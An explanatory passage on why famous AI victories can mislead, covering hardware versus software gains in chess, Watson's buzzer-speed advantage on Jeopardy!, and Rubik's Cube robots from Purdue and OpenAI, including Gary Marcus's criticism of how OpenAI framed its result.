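Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reached a similar result, with very noisy estimates that were consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress in chess. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso (2022) instead compared performance with computing power over time in several fields, including chess, and attributed 49% to 94% of the improvement to computing power. But hardware and software improved over the same decades, so researchers who compare trends can easily credit one with gains from the other.

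The share also depends on where the calculation starts. Doubling the speed may help a good program more than a bad one, just as strong motors helped the new controller more than the old one in the invented robot times at the start of this subject. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) credits the success of game programs to a better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and faster hardware, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

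In 2009, the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 showed how much software had added when it won a tournament in Buenos Aires running on a phone. It scored nine and a half points out of ten while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, and ten games are few, but its rating for the event was higher than any Kasparov ever held. By then, special chips were clearly unnecessary for chess at that level, though they may have been needed in 1997, when nobody had such good software.

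### Watson's buzzer

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show Jeopardy!. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. IBM presented the match as a test of answering questions in ordinary language, but a contestant has to buzz in before the others to answer.

Jeopardy! players may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue. The human players watched for a light, which people take a few tenths of a second to react to, while Watson received an electronic signal and could press its button within about eight milliseconds. People can try to anticipate the light, but few can time it to within a few milliseconds, and anyone who buzzes too early is briefly locked out. Jennings wrote afterwards that the buzzer decides most games because nearly all the contestants know nearly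 all the answers.

An invented example shows how much the buzzer could matter. Suppose each of three players independently knows 70% of the answers. At least one of them knows the answer to

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

of the clues. With equally fast buzzers, each player gets to answer about 32% of the clues. If one player always wins the buzzer, that player answers 70%, and the other two about 14% each. A player who knows no more than the others then answers five times as many clues as either of them. More games would not correct this, because the advantage is a bias.

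But Watson's speed would not have helped without good answers. Within a few seconds, it had to interpret puns and indirect clues, search its stored text for candidate answers, and estimate its confidence in each one. It buzzed only when that confidence was high enough. It answered Toronto to one final clue in the category of US cities, but its confidence estimate limited the loss, since it had bet only $947.

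The televised scores can't show how much of Watson's win came from buzzer speed and how much from knowledge, because nobody knows which clues the humans would have answered correctly if they had been faster. IBM could have measured this by having all three contestants write down an answer to every clue. It could also have delayed Watson's button by a typical human reaction time and replayed many games. A similar test could be done with the drone program Swift.

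### Two kinds of Rubik's Cube robot

In 2025, a robot built by students at Purdue University solved a Rubik's Cube in 0.103 seconds, beating the record of 0.305 seconds set by a Mitsubishi Electric robot in 2024. Computers have been able to work out solutions quickly for decades, although this sounds like the part that requires intelligence. Herbert Kociemba's two-phase algorithm, from the early 1990s, first brings the cube into a smaller set of positions and then solves it using only certain turns. Mathematicians showed in 2010 that no position needs more than 20 turns.

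If the Purdue robot had used all 20 turns and spent no time on anything else, it would have had

0.103 / 20 ≈ 0.005 seconds

for each turn. The motors have to start and stop a face in that time without tearing the cube apart, and the students strengthened its inside for this reason. Cameras and software also have to read the colours quickly. The record is a fine piece of engineering in which mechanics and timing made the difference, since a better solving algorithm could save only a few turns.

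OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, by contrast, was slow and often dropped the cube, but turning a cube with the fingers of one hand is a very hard control problem. A neural network learned to do this in simulation, where the developers kept varying properties such as the cube's size and friction so that the skill would transfer to the real hand. The hand could continue with a rubber glove on or two of its fingers tied together.

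OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26 turns by OpenAI's count, and 60% of the time on the equivalent of 15 turns. These figures come from ten trials, so the hand completed the full solve twice. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the full solve's true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, objected to how OpenAI presented the result. The title of its paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, suggested to many readers that the neural network had worked out the solution, but Kociemba's algorithm chose the turns and the network only carried them out. Marcus also pointed out that the cube in the reported trials contained sensors that measured the position of its faces. OpenAI had disclosed both facts in the paper, so the problem was mainly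 emphasis. His criticism does not undermine the evidence of the hand's dexterity, which the researchers had set out to test.

### How often victories mislead

These cases show that lucky dice, a faster button or an old solver can produce a result that people credit to something else, but not how often this happens. People remember these victories because they were famous and disputed, while uncontroversial successes attract no rival explanation. Berliner also published the evidence against his own program's superiority, which a less candid developer might have left out.

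To estimate the frequency, reviewers would need to list claimed milestones before anyone looked into the disputes. They could then apply the same checks to each one, including those nobody had questioned. Even this would miss some errors, because many contests leave a less complete record than the dice rolls and moves of a backgammon match.
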